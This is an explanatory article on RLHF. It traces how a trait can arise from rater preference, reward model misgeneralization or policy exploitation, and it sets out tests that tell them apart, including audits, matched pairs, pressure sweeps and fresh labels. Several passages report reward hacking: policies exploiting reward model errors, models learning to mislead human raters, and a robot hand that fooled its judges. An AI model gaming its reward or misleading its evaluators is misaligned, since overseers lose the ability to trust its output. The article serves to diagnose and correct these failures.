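# Why models trained on human feedback acquire a trait: rater preference, reward model misgeneralization or policy exploitation

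## How human preferences shape a model, and three sources of a trait

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. It suits tasks where nobody can write down what makes an output good but most people can say which of two they prefer, such as answering questions in a chat window. The method took its present form in 2017, in work on Atari games. OpenAI later applied it to text summaries and then, in 2022, to InstructGPT, a model that followed instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes it as one of several training stages that follow a language model's initial training on web text. The RLHF stage mostly determines style, along with preferences too subtle to quantify.

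Models often leave this stage with a trait that nobody asked for. A trait here means a measurable feature of a model's responses that changes during training, such as their length, the share that agree with the user, or how often a particular word appears. Lambert's examples from early chat models include stock openings like "Certainly!" and constant apologies. Any such trait has three possible explanations. People may really prefer it, the reward model trained on their choices may have generalized from them incorrectly, or training may have found responses that the reward model overrates. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how the training works.

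### From choices to a trained model

OpenAI's work on summaries is a clear example of the steps. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) began with a language model that they had already fine-tuned on summaries of Reddit posts. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy, so this fine-tuned model was the starting policy.

For each post, Stiennon and colleagues drew summaries from several sources, including the current policy, the starting policy and the original poster's own summary. They showed these in pairs to hired raters, who picked the better one. Preference data consists of records of such choices, each containing a prompt, two or more responses, and the response the rater preferred. The team released 64,832 comparisons. These choices are noisy. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the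 researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers agreed on only about 63% of pairs.

Raters are too slow and too expensive to score the huge number of responses that reinforcement learning consumes, so the next step builds a stand-in for them. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that puts out a single number, the score r. Developers fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, which ties the scores of two responses A and B to the chance that a rater picks A:

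P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the score difference. If the scores are equal, A wins 50% of the time. A difference of 0.5 means that A wins 62% of the time, a difference of 1 means 73%, and a difference of 2 means 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these probabilities. Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the choices in the preference data as probable as possible under this formula.

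The formula can also convert choice rates into score differences. If raters pick A over B 62% of the time, the scores that would reproduce their choices differ by about 0.5. These hypothetical scores, called rater utilities here, are on the reward model's scale but describe the raters' preferences. The reward model's scores are estimates of them, so tracing any trait to its source partly means finding where the two differ.

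The next step is reinforcement learning. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm (Stiennon and colleagues used a common one called PPO) changes the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. Without a restraint, language models often end up producing nonsense text that scores well, so developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting policy. Drift is usually measured by the KL divergence, which averages, over the responses that the new policy produces, the logarithm of how much more probable each has become than it was under the starting policy. It is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows fast when the new policy favours responses that the starting policy almost never produced. A response whose probability rose from one in a thousand to one in ten enters the average as 4.6, the natural logarithm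 of 100. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to keep the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep its outputs close to the reward model's training data. According to Lambert, most RLHF systems still use it in 2026.

Best-of-n selection is a simpler way to use a reward model, and it leaves the policy unchanged. It samples n responses to the same prompt from the starting policy, scores them all with the reward model and returns the one with the highest score. A larger n selects more strongly for responses that the reward model scores highly.

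*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) treats weakening the KL penalty and raising n as two ways to increase optimization pressure, meaning how hard the policy is pushed towards high scores. In theory, the penalized objective has an exact solution, in which the trained policy gives each response its starting probability multiplied by e^(βr), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Here r is the response's score, and β rises as the penalty weakens. Suppose an invented trait appears in 20% of the starting policy's responses and adds exactly 0.5 to a response's score, other things equal. The share of responses with the trait rises to 29% at β = 1, 65% at β = 4 and 97% at β = 10. So raters who pick the trait 62% of the time can end up with a model that shows it almost always, without any malfunction. Real training only approximates this solution, but the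 arithmetic shows why a trait's frequency alone is weak evidence of its origin. According to Shapira and colleagues, optimization amplifies a tilt in the reward but does not create one.

### Preference, misgeneralization, exploitation

Summary length is a convenient example for asking where a trait comes from. In OpenAI's work on summarization, Stiennon and colleagues found that their policies had learned to write longer summaries, and that length explained about a third of the gap in quality ratings between the larger RLHF model and its supervised counterpart. Even after a correction for length, raters preferred that model's summaries to the human-written ones about 65% of the time. So some of what the raters rewarded was correlated with length, but these results don't show how heavily the reward model weighted length itself, or whether that weight was right.

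The simplest explanation is faithful rater preference, where the trait grows because raters prefer it and the reward model records this correctly. In the example, raters shown two ordinary summaries choose the longer one 62% of the time, and the reward model scores it 0.5 higher.

In reward model misgeneralization, the trait grows because the reward model scores it more highly than raters do, and this error is already visible on ordinary responses. For example, the longer summaries in the preference data may also have covered more of the post, and raters may have chosen them for their coverage. A reward model can fit those choices nearly as well by rewarding length. If raters compared a long and a short summary with the same coverage, they would split evenly, but the reward model would still score the long one 0.5 higher.

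Policy exploitation means that the trait grows because optimization reaches responses that are rare in the preference data and that the reward model overrates. OpenAI's team kept only posts whose human summaries had 24 to 48 tokens (word fragments). Suppose a later policy has no length limit and drifts to summaries of 120 tokens. Raters have rarely compared summaries that long, so the data barely constrain their score, which may be far too high. The invented numbers below compare the three patterns. Each is a score difference in favour of the longer summary.

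| Source of the longer summaries | Both of ordinary length: rater utility | Both of ordinary length: reward model | 120 tokens against 48: rater utility | 120 tokens against 48: reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful rater preference | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reward model misgeneralization | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Policy exploitation | 0 | 0 | −1 | 2 |

In the bottom row, the reward model predicts that the 120-token summary will win 88% of comparisons, but raters would choose it 27% of the time.

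A reward model can faithfully record raters' preferences even when they prefer something false or bad for them. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) therefore distinguish three rewards: what developers want (such as a correct answer), what people approve when judging under time pressure, and the automatic score used in training. In their experiments, approval rose after RLHF while correctness barely changed. A trait that grows because raters approve of wrong answers still counts as rater preference here, since the reward model has learned their judgments accurately. Pairwise comparisons can also produce odd preferences. Suppose a rater always sees a value of 1 in type A answers, while type B answers are worth 10 but the rater notices that value only 40% of the time and otherwise sees none. The rater sees an average value of 4 in B, yet A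 wins 60% of the comparisons.

Misgeneralization and exploitation overlap. Both require the reward model to score some responses above their rater utility. In misgeneralization, the error appears on ordinary responses from the starting policy, while in exploitation it appears only on responses that optimization leads to. A reward model that slightly overrates length at 40 tokens and greatly overrates it at 120 has both problems, and how much each contributes depends on the optimization pressure. Shapira and colleagues show that under weak pressure, a trait grows if responses with it score higher on average. Under strong pressure, a few rare responses with extreme scores can dominate, so a trait that weak pressure would reduce can grow.

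Optimization also tends to find such errors. A reward model is least accurate away from its training data, which is "precisely where the policy will learn to go" (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

### An earlier way of sorting, and two other origins

That survey, by Casper and colleagues, was the first large attempt to organize RLHF's known faults, which it sorted by stage of the pipeline. The problems with human feedback included careless or biased evaluators, tasks too hard for people to judge, and the limits of the pairwise format. One example was a simulated robot hand meant to grasp an object. Its human judges saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move between the camera and the object instead of reaching for it. The problems with the reward model included misgeneralization and "reward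 hacking", a broad term for scoring well on a proxy while missing the goal. The policy problems were failures that can occur even when the reward accurately reflects human evaluations. Another group covered the joint training of reward model and policy.

Their scheme does not match the three sources exactly. Policy exploitation, despite its name, falls mostly under their reward model heading, because the fault lies in the scores. Their definition of reward hacking is also broader, since it includes policies that win real human approval without real benefit. They catalogued what could go wrong at each stage but did not claim to show which fault had produced which trait. For instance, they said it was unclear how far RLHF was responsible for flattery. Lambert, in an edition dated September 2026, still describes matching training errors to failures as an open research question.

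A trait may already be present in the starting policy, and an observer who sees only the finished model can mistake it for the effect of any of the three sources. RLHF begins with the starting policy and uses a KL penalty to keep the model close to it, so the policy's habits influence the result in two ways. Only a comparison with the starting policy can show whether reinforcement learning added anything. Inherited habits can also affect what the reward model learns. Casper and colleagues note that if confident wording and correct answers go together in the starting policy's output, the reward model will learn that confidence is good and training will reinforce it.

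The other is a habit that training rewards in one setting and that then spreads to others. For example, raters may rightly prefer long summaries of complicated legal questions, and the reward model may score those summaries correctly, yet the policy learns to write at length about everything. The survey's nearest category is policy misgeneralization, in which a policy learns the wrong goal from correct rewards because that goal coincided with the right one during training. Checking the rewards for errors would therefore not reveal the cause.

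### Different repairs

It matters which source produced a trait, because a fix aimed at one source can leave another untouched or make it worse. When raters prefer the trait, the fix is to change what developers ask of them, or whom they ask. Before 2020, an OpenAI summarization project produced a model that mostly copied sentences from the original text. Its raters liked the copied sentences, but the researchers thought the summaries were poor. In response, Stiennon and colleagues gave their raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room for questions and continuous checks on agreement. A better-fitting reward model would not have helped the earlier project, because it would have reproduced the raters' preference for copying more exactly.

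When a trait comes from misgeneralization, the reward model and its data need correcting, not the raters. Wang and colleagues found that a reward model trained on only the tenth of pairs with the strongest preferences soon fitted them almost perfectly by picking up surface patterns. Softer labels, which stop the model from becoming fully certain of any choice, made it markedly better on pairs it had not seen. Increasing the KL penalty would also shrink the trait, but it would hold back everything else the raters wanted too.

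Limiting the optimization is worthwhile when a trait comes from policy exploitation. Developers can do this with a stronger KL penalty, a smaller n in best-of-n sampling, or earlier stopping. Alternatively, they can collect new human preferences on the trained policy's own outputs and refit the reward model to them, so that it has been trained on the kinds of responses the policy now produces. Casper and colleagues write that collecting labels too often wastes some of them, while collecting them too seldom lets the policy move into regions where the reward model's scores mean little. They add that without some human labels from those regions, it is difficult even to notice that this has happened.

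## The measurements that tell the three sources apart

Developers need to know which source they face to choose among these repairs, but they can't identify it from the finished model's behaviour. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that, in general, a trained policy can perform poorly because of its reward model or because of the optimization, and that tests of the policy alone cannot distinguish the two. Researchers therefore have to measure at several points in the pipeline. A theorem by Shapira and colleagues helps to identify which quantities matter, because it gives the exact amount by which a trait grows.

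### How much a trait grows

Take a single prompt. Let t be 1 for responses with the trait and 0 for the rest, so that the average of t over the starting policy's responses is the trait's starting frequency, p. In the idealized solution described earlier, training multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr), where r is its score, and then rescales. The new frequency is therefore the average of t × e^(βr) divided by the average of e^(βr), with both averages running over the starting policy's responses. Subtracting p gives

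change in frequency = Cov(t, e^(βr)) / average of e^(βr)

Cov is the covariance, the average of a product minus the product of the averages. It is positive when responses with the trait tend to have larger values of e^(βr), and then the trait grows. Under weak optimization pressure, β is small and e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the formula reduces to

change in frequency ≈ β × Cov(t, r) = β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

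The reward gap is the mean score of responses with the trait minus the mean score of those without it. Because of the factor p(1 − p), a given gap changes the trait's frequency most when half of the starting policy's responses have the trait, and hardly at all when nearly all or nearly none do.

Shapira and colleagues stop at the learned reward. Separating the sources takes one more step, which is not in their paper. Write each score as the rater utility plus an error, r = u + e. (*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024), a theoretical paper on imperfect rewards, also divides the reward into a utility and an error, but its utility stands for true quality and not for raters' choices.) Covariances add, so

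change in frequency ≈ β × Cov(t, u) + β × Cov(t, e)

The first term is faithful rater preference, the growth that would occur if the reward model matched raters' preferences perfectly. The second is reward model misgeneralization, the growth due to the reward model's error on the starting policy's ordinary responses. Both can contribute to the growth of a single trait. Suppose a trait appears in 20% of responses, raters value it at 0.2 and the reward model scores it at 0.5. At β = 1 the trait grows by about 8 percentage points, of which 3.2 come from the raters' preference and 4.8 from the reward model's error.

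This step matters because Shapira and colleagues mostly analyse a reward model with unlimited data and capacity. If the raters' choices also fit the Bradley-Terry formula, such a model reproduces them exactly, so it adds no error and every gap comes from the raters. The theorem about growth holds for any reward, but the conclusion that a gap reflects human preferences depends on these assumptions, and they acknowledge that deployed systems learn from finite data. Even unlimited data may not remove the error if preferences don't fit on a single scale. In their example with four possible responses, the score differences implied by the raters' choices favour the trait by 0.32 on average, yet the best-fitting reward model scores responses with the trait 0.07 lower.

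The theorem also applies to each prompt separately, since the idealized solution can adjust the responses to one prompt without changing the others. But a real policy uses the same parameters for every prompt, so training on some prompts can change its responses to others. If a trait grows on prompts where the reward model gives it no advantage, training probably rewarded it on other prompts and it then spread. To detect this, developers need to measure the reward gap on each type of prompt and not just overall.

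Approximating e^(βr) as 1 + βr misses policy exploitation because it underweights high-scoring responses. The approximation is accurate when βr is small, but at β = 1 it gives a response with a score of 8 a weight of 9, when the true weight is 2,981.

### Three invented traits

Suppose a chat model can acquire three habits: including a worked example, using bullet points, and repeating its conclusion several times. The numbers below are invented. Responses without the habit score 0, and nothing else affects the score.

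| Habit | Starting frequency | Reward gap | Raters' own gap | Frequency at β = 1 | Win rate predicted by the reward model | Win rate with raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 20% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 29% | 62% | 62% |
| Bullet points | 20% | 0.5 | 0 | 29% | 62% | 50% |
| Repeated conclusions | 0.1% | 8 | −1 | 75% | 99.97% | 27% |

Raters prefer worked examples, and the reward model learned that preference accurately. The weak-pressure formula predicts that the use of worked examples will rise by 8 points to 28%, close to the exact value of 29%. The use of bullet points rises by the same amount, but because of reward model misgeneralization. The trained model's output and the reward model's scores can't distinguish the two cases. Only new human comparisons of responses with and without each habit can, because raters pick the response with a worked example 62% of the time but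 split evenly over bullet points.

Repeating conclusions is a case of policy exploitation. The weak-pressure formula predicts that its frequency will rise by 0.8 points at β = 1, with a fall of 0.1 from the raters' dislike and a rise of 0.9 from the reward model's error. But the true frequency is 5% at β = 0.5 and 75% at β = 1. The habit is also easy to miss before training, because a developer who reads 500 of the starting policy's responses has a 61% chance of seeing no example.

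A mirror image of a case that Shapira and colleagues construct illustrates the reversal under strong pressure mentioned earlier. Suppose every response without a trait scores 1. Responses with the trait score 0, except for one in a hundred that scores 10, so their mean is 0.1. If 20% of responses have the trait at first, weak pressure (β = 0.1) reduces that share to just under 19%, while strong pressure (β = 1) raises it to 95%, almost entirely because of the few responses that score 10.

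Whether the KL penalty stops a policy from exploiting the reward model's errors depends on how common very large errors are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* proves that when the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve, some policies reach arbitrarily high reward under the penalty with almost no gain in utility. When the error is light-tailed and independent of utility, optimizing under the penalty does raise utility. Developers therefore need to know how large the reward model's rare errors are, as well as its average error.

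### Why reward scores and held-out accuracy settle nothing

Training spreads all three habits because they raise the average reward score. The worst habit, repeating conclusions, raises it most. At β = 1, it increases the mean score from 0.008 to about 6, while mean rater utility falls from about 0 to −0.75. The score measures how well the optimizer has worked, so Bista (2026) warns in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* against evaluating a system only with the reward model that trained it.

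Held-out accuracy is the share of unused preference pairs on which the reward model picks the same response as the rater. These pairs usually come from the same collection as the training pairs. If responses with bullet points are also more complete throughout that collection, a reward model that favors bullet points rather than completeness will still choose correctly on the held-out pairs. Held-out accuracy also barely reflects how the reward model treats repeated conclusions. Only about 0.2% of pairs drawn from the starting policy contain exactly one response with that habit, and ranking all of them the wrong way round would lower accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

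A reward model's accuracy only partly predicts the quality of the policy trained against it. Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on the same preference data, flipping a different share of the labels for each. They then used each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as imperfect copies of it. A copy's accuracy predicted the quality of the resulting policy fairly well under best-of-n selection (a rank correlation of 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement) and less well under reinforcement learning (0.61). Copies with similar accuracy could still produce policies of quite different quality. For reinforcement learning, accuracy on the best responses was a better predictor, which fits the idea that a policy under strong optimization pressure ends up among top-scoring responses. The exact correlations may not carry over to human raters, because the "true" reward was itself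 a model and the reinforcement learning ran without a KL penalty.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) studied methods that train the policy directly on preference data, without a separate reward model. Such a policy still implies a score for every response. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of these implied scores had no discernible relationship with policy quality. Low accuracy is not decisive either, because a good policy often does not need a perfectly accurate reward model, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023).

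### Auditing the preference data

The easiest test needs no new labels. An auditor finds the pairs in the preference data in which only one response has the trait, and counts how often raters chose that response. Pairs in which both responses have the trait, or neither does, don't directly show whether raters prefer it.

With a faithful preference, raters choose responses with the trait at about the rate the reward model implies, even after the auditor controls for other qualities. With misgeneralization, raters may also choose the trait more often overall, but this advantage shrinks or disappears among responses of similar completeness and accuracy. With exploitation, the trait is rare in the comparisons. Ten thousand pairs from the starting policy would contain about 20 with a single repeated conclusion. An auditor could find these by looking for them, but they would not stand out.

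Counting wins can mislead. If 85% of the responses with some trait have a rater utility of 0.5, the other 15% have a utility of −4, and responses without the trait have a utility of 0, raters would choose the trait in 53% of mixed pairs. But its average utility would be −0.175, so weak optimization would make it rarer. Shapira and colleagues therefore convert choice rates into score differences before averaging them. An auditor with only one choice per pair has to group similar pairs first, because a single choice gives a rate of 0% or 100%, which corresponds to an infinite score difference.

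The paper also shows that the learned reward gap is at least the raters' own gap (their average score difference on mixed pairs) minus ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the average error in the reward model's predicted choice rates on those pairs, and all the choice rates lie between δ and 1 − δ. If the rates lie between 10% and 90% and the predictions are off by 3 percentage points on average, the subtracted term is 0.33, so a raters' gap of 0.5 guarantees a learned gap of at least about 0.17. With an average error of 5 points, the term is 0.56, and the same raters' gap no longer guarantees a positive learned gap.

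Poor records can also prevent an auditor from telling a stable preference from a temporary one. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), datasets do not reliably identify their raters and seldom record the state a rater was in or what the rater had already seen. Some judgments may not express a preference at all. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) analysed PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers, and found that identical content had received ratings across the whole scale. Casper and colleagues observe that a reward model can generalize wrongly from correctly labelled data, so even perfect records could not rule out misgeneralization.

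### Showing matched pairs to raters and to the reward model

An audit is limited to the pairs people happened to compare, but an experimenter can construct pairs that differ only in the trait. For bullet points, the experimenter could rewrite a bulleted answer as paragraphs with the same content. The reward model scores both versions, and new raters choose between them without seeing the scores. In the split formula, the raters' choices give the utility gap, and subtracting that from the reward model's gap gives the error.

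Worked examples would produce a gap of 0.5 from both the raters and the reward model, while bullet points would produce 0.5 from the reward model and 0 from the raters. If a trait comes from exploitation, the two measurements may agree on ordinary versions of it and differ only on the extreme versions that the trained policy produces. The experimenter should therefore include pairs as extreme as the final policy's output. For example, if the policy repeats its conclusion five times, a test with one repeated sentence reveals little about it.

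Pairs of responses that differ only in the trait are hard to construct. A language model asked to remove bullet points may also shorten the answer, change its tone or drop a caveat. *RATE* (2024) addresses this problem by rewriting each response twice, first to change the trait and then to change it back. If the twice-rewritten responses have a different distribution of scores from the originals, the rewriting changed something besides the trait, and the method uses the second rewrite to correct for it. Shapira and colleagues, who generated agreeing and correcting answers with two different sets of instructions, warn that part of the gap they measured may reflect an encouraging style rather than agreement.

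Telling a 62% preference from an even split takes about 130 independent choices, for an 80% chance of detection at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a gap of 0.1, at which raters choose the trait 52.5% of the time, takes about 3,100. Yet under strong pressure (β = 10), a gap of 0.1 is enough to raise a trait from 20% to 40%. A small study that finds no preference therefore can't rule out a slight rater preference that the reward model learned accurately and training amplified.

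### Asking people about the trained policy's own outputs

Fresh human judgments are new choices people make about the trained policy's responses, and the reward model must not have trained on them. They are the most important test because they cover the responses where the reward model is least reliable. For each pair of responses, the experimenter converts the difference in reward scores into a predicted win rate for one response and compares it with how often people choose that response.

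If the trait comes from rater preference, people choose it as often as the reward model predicts, and if it comes from misgeneralization or exploitation, they choose it less often. To separate these last two, the experimenter must run the same comparison on the starting policy's responses. If the reward model overrates the trait there too, it has misgeneralized. If it overrates the trait only in the trained policy's responses, the policy has exploited it. In the invented example, bullet points would win 50% of comparisons on both sets of responses instead of the predicted 62%. Repeated conclusions would win 27% instead of the predicted 99.97%, but the starting policy's sample would probably contain too few of them to show any problem.

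When people compare responses from the trained policy and the starting policy, they judge the whole response, so improvements elsewhere can hide a trait they dislike. If training raised a response's utility by 0.8 through better content and lowered it by 0.3 through a bad habit, people would still prefer the trained policy's response 62% of the time. A better test is to have people compare the trained policy's responses with and without the trait, or to edit the trait out of a response and show people both versions.

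The fresh raters should come from the same pool as the original ones and follow the same instructions. Otherwise, a disagreement may show only that different people want different things. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* recommends giving a rater the same item twice to check whether their answers are stable, and randomizing the order of responses to estimate how much position matters. Raters and the reward model can also agree on a wrong answer, since Wen, Zhong and colleagues showed that people can approve of wrong answers.

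Human judgments are slow to collect, so many developers use another language model as the judge. *ODIN* (2024) cautions that such judges can share biases with the reward model, and that the policy may learn to exploit those biases. If both models favor bullet points, for example, the judge would agree with the reward model, and a misgeneralization would look like a preference learned faithfully from human raters.

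Average scores can mislead as well. *CogEvol* (2026), on training models to generate learning environments, compared its reward, which came from an AI judge, with independent human ratings of 128 generated pages. On a scale from 0 to 1, the reward averaged 0.54 and the human ratings 0.25. If the judge overrated every page by the same amount, the excess would not affect training, because adding a constant to all scores leaves the differences between them unchanged. The excess matters only if the judge overrates some kinds of page more than others. An experimenter therefore needs to compare the two sets of scores response by response, or at least separately for responses with and without the trait.

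### Varying the optimization pressure

Another test is to train several policies from the same starting policy and reward model, with different KL penalties, and measure the trait in each. In the simplest case, the trait adds the same amount to every response's score, and its odds (its frequency divided by the frequency of its absence) multiply by the same factor for each unit of β. Worked examples and bullet points would then follow identical curves, so the curve alone doesn't separate preference from misgeneralization. People also have to judge the outputs at each KL penalty, as crowdworkers did with snapshots from different stages of training in Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022).

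The sweep is most useful for detecting exploitation. If a trait is almost absent at low pressure and then becomes dominant, or first declines and then grows, this suggests that rare, high-scoring responses are driving it. In that case, human approval should rise at first and fall once those responses become common. If the trait is a misgeneralization that raters dislike, the harm begins at the lowest pressure, although other improvements may mask it for a while.

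Rafailov and colleagues found a rise and fall of this kind when they trained models of three sizes on Reddit summaries with seven strengths of KL penalty. Quality, as judged by GPT-4, improved and then declined as the policies moved further from the starting policy. In some runs with weaker penalties, it peaked after only a quarter of the training data. Rafailov and colleagues list two common explanations for such declines: the policy reaches unfamiliar responses that the reward overrates, or the reward has picked up misleading correlations. These come close to exploitation and misgeneralization, but we can't tell them apart from a rise and fall in overall quality.

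A sweep using best-of-n selection takes less compute because it doesn't require training a new policy. Shapira and colleagues derive an exact formula for best-of-n, in which each response's weight depends on its rank among the starting policy's responses and not on the size of its score. A response that beats the rest by 8 points therefore has no more influence than one that beats them by 1. A rare trait also has to appear among the n samples before the reward model can select it. If repeated conclusions always scored highest, best-of-n would return one 1.6% of the time at n = 16, 6% at n = 64 and 63% at n = 1,000. A sweep that stops at 64 could therefore miss a habit that reinforcement learning would raise to 75%.

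### Retraining the reward model

A developer can also train a second reward model and check whether it rewards the trait equally. Changing only the random seed shows how much of the reward depends on chance in training. Starting from a different language model shows how much depends on what the original had already learned, and using new preference data shows how much depends on the particular comparisons or raters.

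A rater preference that the reward model has learned correctly should survive all these changes if the new data come from similar raters. Different raters may want something different. A misgeneralization may vary with the seed or the base model if the preference data don't determine the trait's value. But if the data contain a strong misleading correlation, every reward model trained on them may learn it. In the bullet-point example, gaps of 0.5 and −0.1 from two seeds would be evidence of error. Gaps of 0.5 from both would fit either a preference or a shared mistake, and only human choices on matched pairs could show which it was.

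The second reward model can reveal exploitation by scoring the outputs of a policy trained against the first. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* reports a test of this kind, in which policies were trained against one set of reward models and scored by a separate set. As the scores from the first set rose, the scores from the two sets diverged. The paper interprets this as a sign that the policies had over-optimized and that the first set of reward models had become overconfident. Larger reward models were more robust, and policies trained against small ones eventually performed poorly when judged by a reward model with 52 billion parameters. This check misses exploitation when both reward models overrate the same response.

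### Adding fresh labels and repeating the training

The final test is to apply the relabelling repair described earlier, then train again from the same starting policy. A trait that comes from rater preference should return at about the same strength, since the new choices match the old ones.

Exploitation should shrink sharply after the reward model is refitted. In the example, once the refitted model gives repeated conclusions their rater utility of −1, their frequency at β = 1 drops from 75% to 0.04%. The new policy may find a different response that the refitted model overrates, so one round of refitting doesn't prove that the problem is gone.

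Relabelling has a less predictable effect on a trait caused by misgeneralization. If the new pairs still combine bullet points with more complete answers, the refitted reward model can keep its mistake. The trait should decline only if the new labels include pairs that separate the two, such as equally complete answers with and without bullet points. A trait that survives one round of relabelling may therefore come from either a real rater preference or a misgeneralization that the new data failed to correct. Developers should also keep the optimization pressure equal in both rounds, because a weaker second round would reduce any trait, whatever its source.

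The table sets out the result to expect from each test if only one source is at work.

| Test | Faithful rater preference | Reward model misgeneralization | Policy exploitation | What can spoil it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit of the preference data | Raters favour the trait, even among otherwise similar responses | Any advantage shrinks among otherwise similar responses | Too few examples to judge | Other qualities that accompany the trait; missing information about raters |
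| Matched pairs | Raters and reward model show the same gap | Reward model shows a larger gap than raters | Agreement on ordinary versions, disagreement on extreme ones | Rewrites that change more than the trait; too few choices |
| Fresh human judgments of policy outputs | People choose the trait as often as the reward model predicts | People choose it less often than predicted, on the starting policy's outputs as well | People choose it far less often than predicted, but only on the trained policy's outputs | Different raters or instructions; AI judges that share the reward model's bias |
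| Sweep of optimization pressure | Trait grows steadily, and people still favour it | Trait grows steadily, without the approval that the reward model predicts | Trait appears late or reverses direction, and approval falls | No human judgments along the way; a range too narrow to reach rare responses |
| Retrained reward model | Every version credits the trait | Credit may vary with the seed, base model or data | Versions disagree about the trained policy's outputs | Errors that all versions share; raters with different preferences |
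| Fresh labels and repeated training | Trait returns at about the same strength | Trait declines only if the new labels separate it from other qualities | Trait declines sharply, though another may replace it | Different optimization pressure in the second round |

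## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: reward model predictions against new human votes

In 2022, Anthropic ran an early full-scale version of the fresh-judgment test on a chat assistant, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The team saved snapshots of the policy during reinforcement learning, and crowdworkers compared them in conversation. The team then checked the crowdworkers' choices against the gains that the reward model (the paper calls it a preference model) had predicted for those snapshots. The reward model had overestimated the gains, and an appendix traces the source of the overestimate.

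### Putting scores and votes on one scale

Each crowdworker chatted with two models at once. At every turn both models wrote a reply and the worker chose one, which counted as a win for the model that wrote it. The team discarded comparisons in which the worker was unsure and used the win counts to estimate an Elo score for each snapshot. Elo is a rating system from chess, in which the gap between two players' ratings gives the odds that one beats the other. A 100-point lead means winning 64% of the time, and a 400-point lead means winning 91% of the time.

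The Elo formula is the Bradley-Terry formula in different units. A difference of 1 in reward score equals about 174 Elo points, so a snapshot whose replies score 0.5 higher than the starting policy's should be rated 87 points higher and win 62% of comparisons between the two. The starting policy was a 52-billion-parameter model that Anthropic had trained to answer as it would after reading sample dialogues with a helpful, honest and harmless assistant.

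The conversion only works if the reward model's scores are calibrated, meaning that they predict the right win rates. On ordinary held-out comparisons, reward models trained only on helpfulness data were very well calibrated, and those trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data together were slightly underconfident. But accuracy was lower on pairs in which both replies had high scores. The team thought this was because good replies are harder to tell apart, the training data contained few of them, and their scores lie close together. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy towards these high-scoring replies. The KL penalty did little to prevent this, since the team set it so low that they thought it might be unnecessary.

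Crowdworkers preferred the later snapshots by a wide margin, but the reward model had predicted an even wider one. The paper plots this gap but gives no number for it in the text, which says only that the predictions "significantly overestimate" the Elo scores from votes. In an invented example, a snapshot's average reward model score is 2 points above the starting policy's, which predicts a lead of about 350 Elo points, or an 88% win rate. If crowdworkers choose the snapshot 76% of the time, its real lead is 200 points, which leaves about 150 points of the predicted lead to explain.

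### Taking the gap apart

The appendix lists three possible causes. One is that the reward model and the crowdworkers saw different conversations. For the reward model's predictions, each snapshot wrote a single reply at the end of a conversation that other models had produced, while in the crowdworkers' test, the two snapshots being compared wrote every reply.

Another possible cause is that score differences may not add up across comparisons. If snapshot A beats B by 2 points and B beats C by 2 points, and both figures are accurate, adding them gives A a 4-point lead over C and a predicted win rate of 98%, but people might choose A less often than that. The remaining possibility, and the only one that amounts to misgeneralization or exploitation, is that the reward model rates the policy's replies higher than people do.

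To separate the causes, the team calculated the snapshots' Elo scores in four ways.

| Measurement | Conversations | How the Elo scores arise |
|---|---|---|
| Naive prediction | Existing conversations, with one new reply from the snapshot | Average reward score, converted to Elo |
| Average score on live data | The crowdworkers' own conversations | Average reward score, converted to Elo |
| Reward model's ranking on live data | The crowdworkers' own conversations | The higher-scoring reply in each pair counts as the winner |
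| Crowdworkers' preferences | The crowdworkers' own conversations | The reply that the crowdworker chose counts as the winner |

Counting winners instead of averaging scores made no significant difference, so the conversion from scores to Elo was not the main problem. Changing the conversations had a large effect. For the same snapshots, the reward model's scores implied smaller gains on the crowdworkers' conversations than on the held-out prompts. The team concluded that this shift explained a significant part of the gap. Disagreement between the reward model and the crowdworkers about the same replies can account only for the rest.

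Even that remainder is not a clean measure of the reward model's errors, for a reason that the appendix doesn't list. People's choices are noisy, while the reward model's ranking always picks the higher-scoring reply. If one reply scores 0.1 higher, people whose utilities match the scores exactly would pick it only 52.5% of the time. Suppose a new snapshot's replies score 0.5 higher than the starting policy's on average, and the difference varies between pairs along a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.7. The average score then implies a lead of 87 Elo points. The reward model's ranking favours the new snapshot in 62% of pairs, a lead of 82 points. People would choose it in only 58% of pairs, a lead of 58 points, even though the reward model makes no errors in this example. These invented numbers reproduce the appendix's pattern, in which scores and rankings nearly agree and the votes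 fall below both. Averaging the win probabilities that the reward model assigns to individual pairs would give a fairer prediction, which is 58% here.

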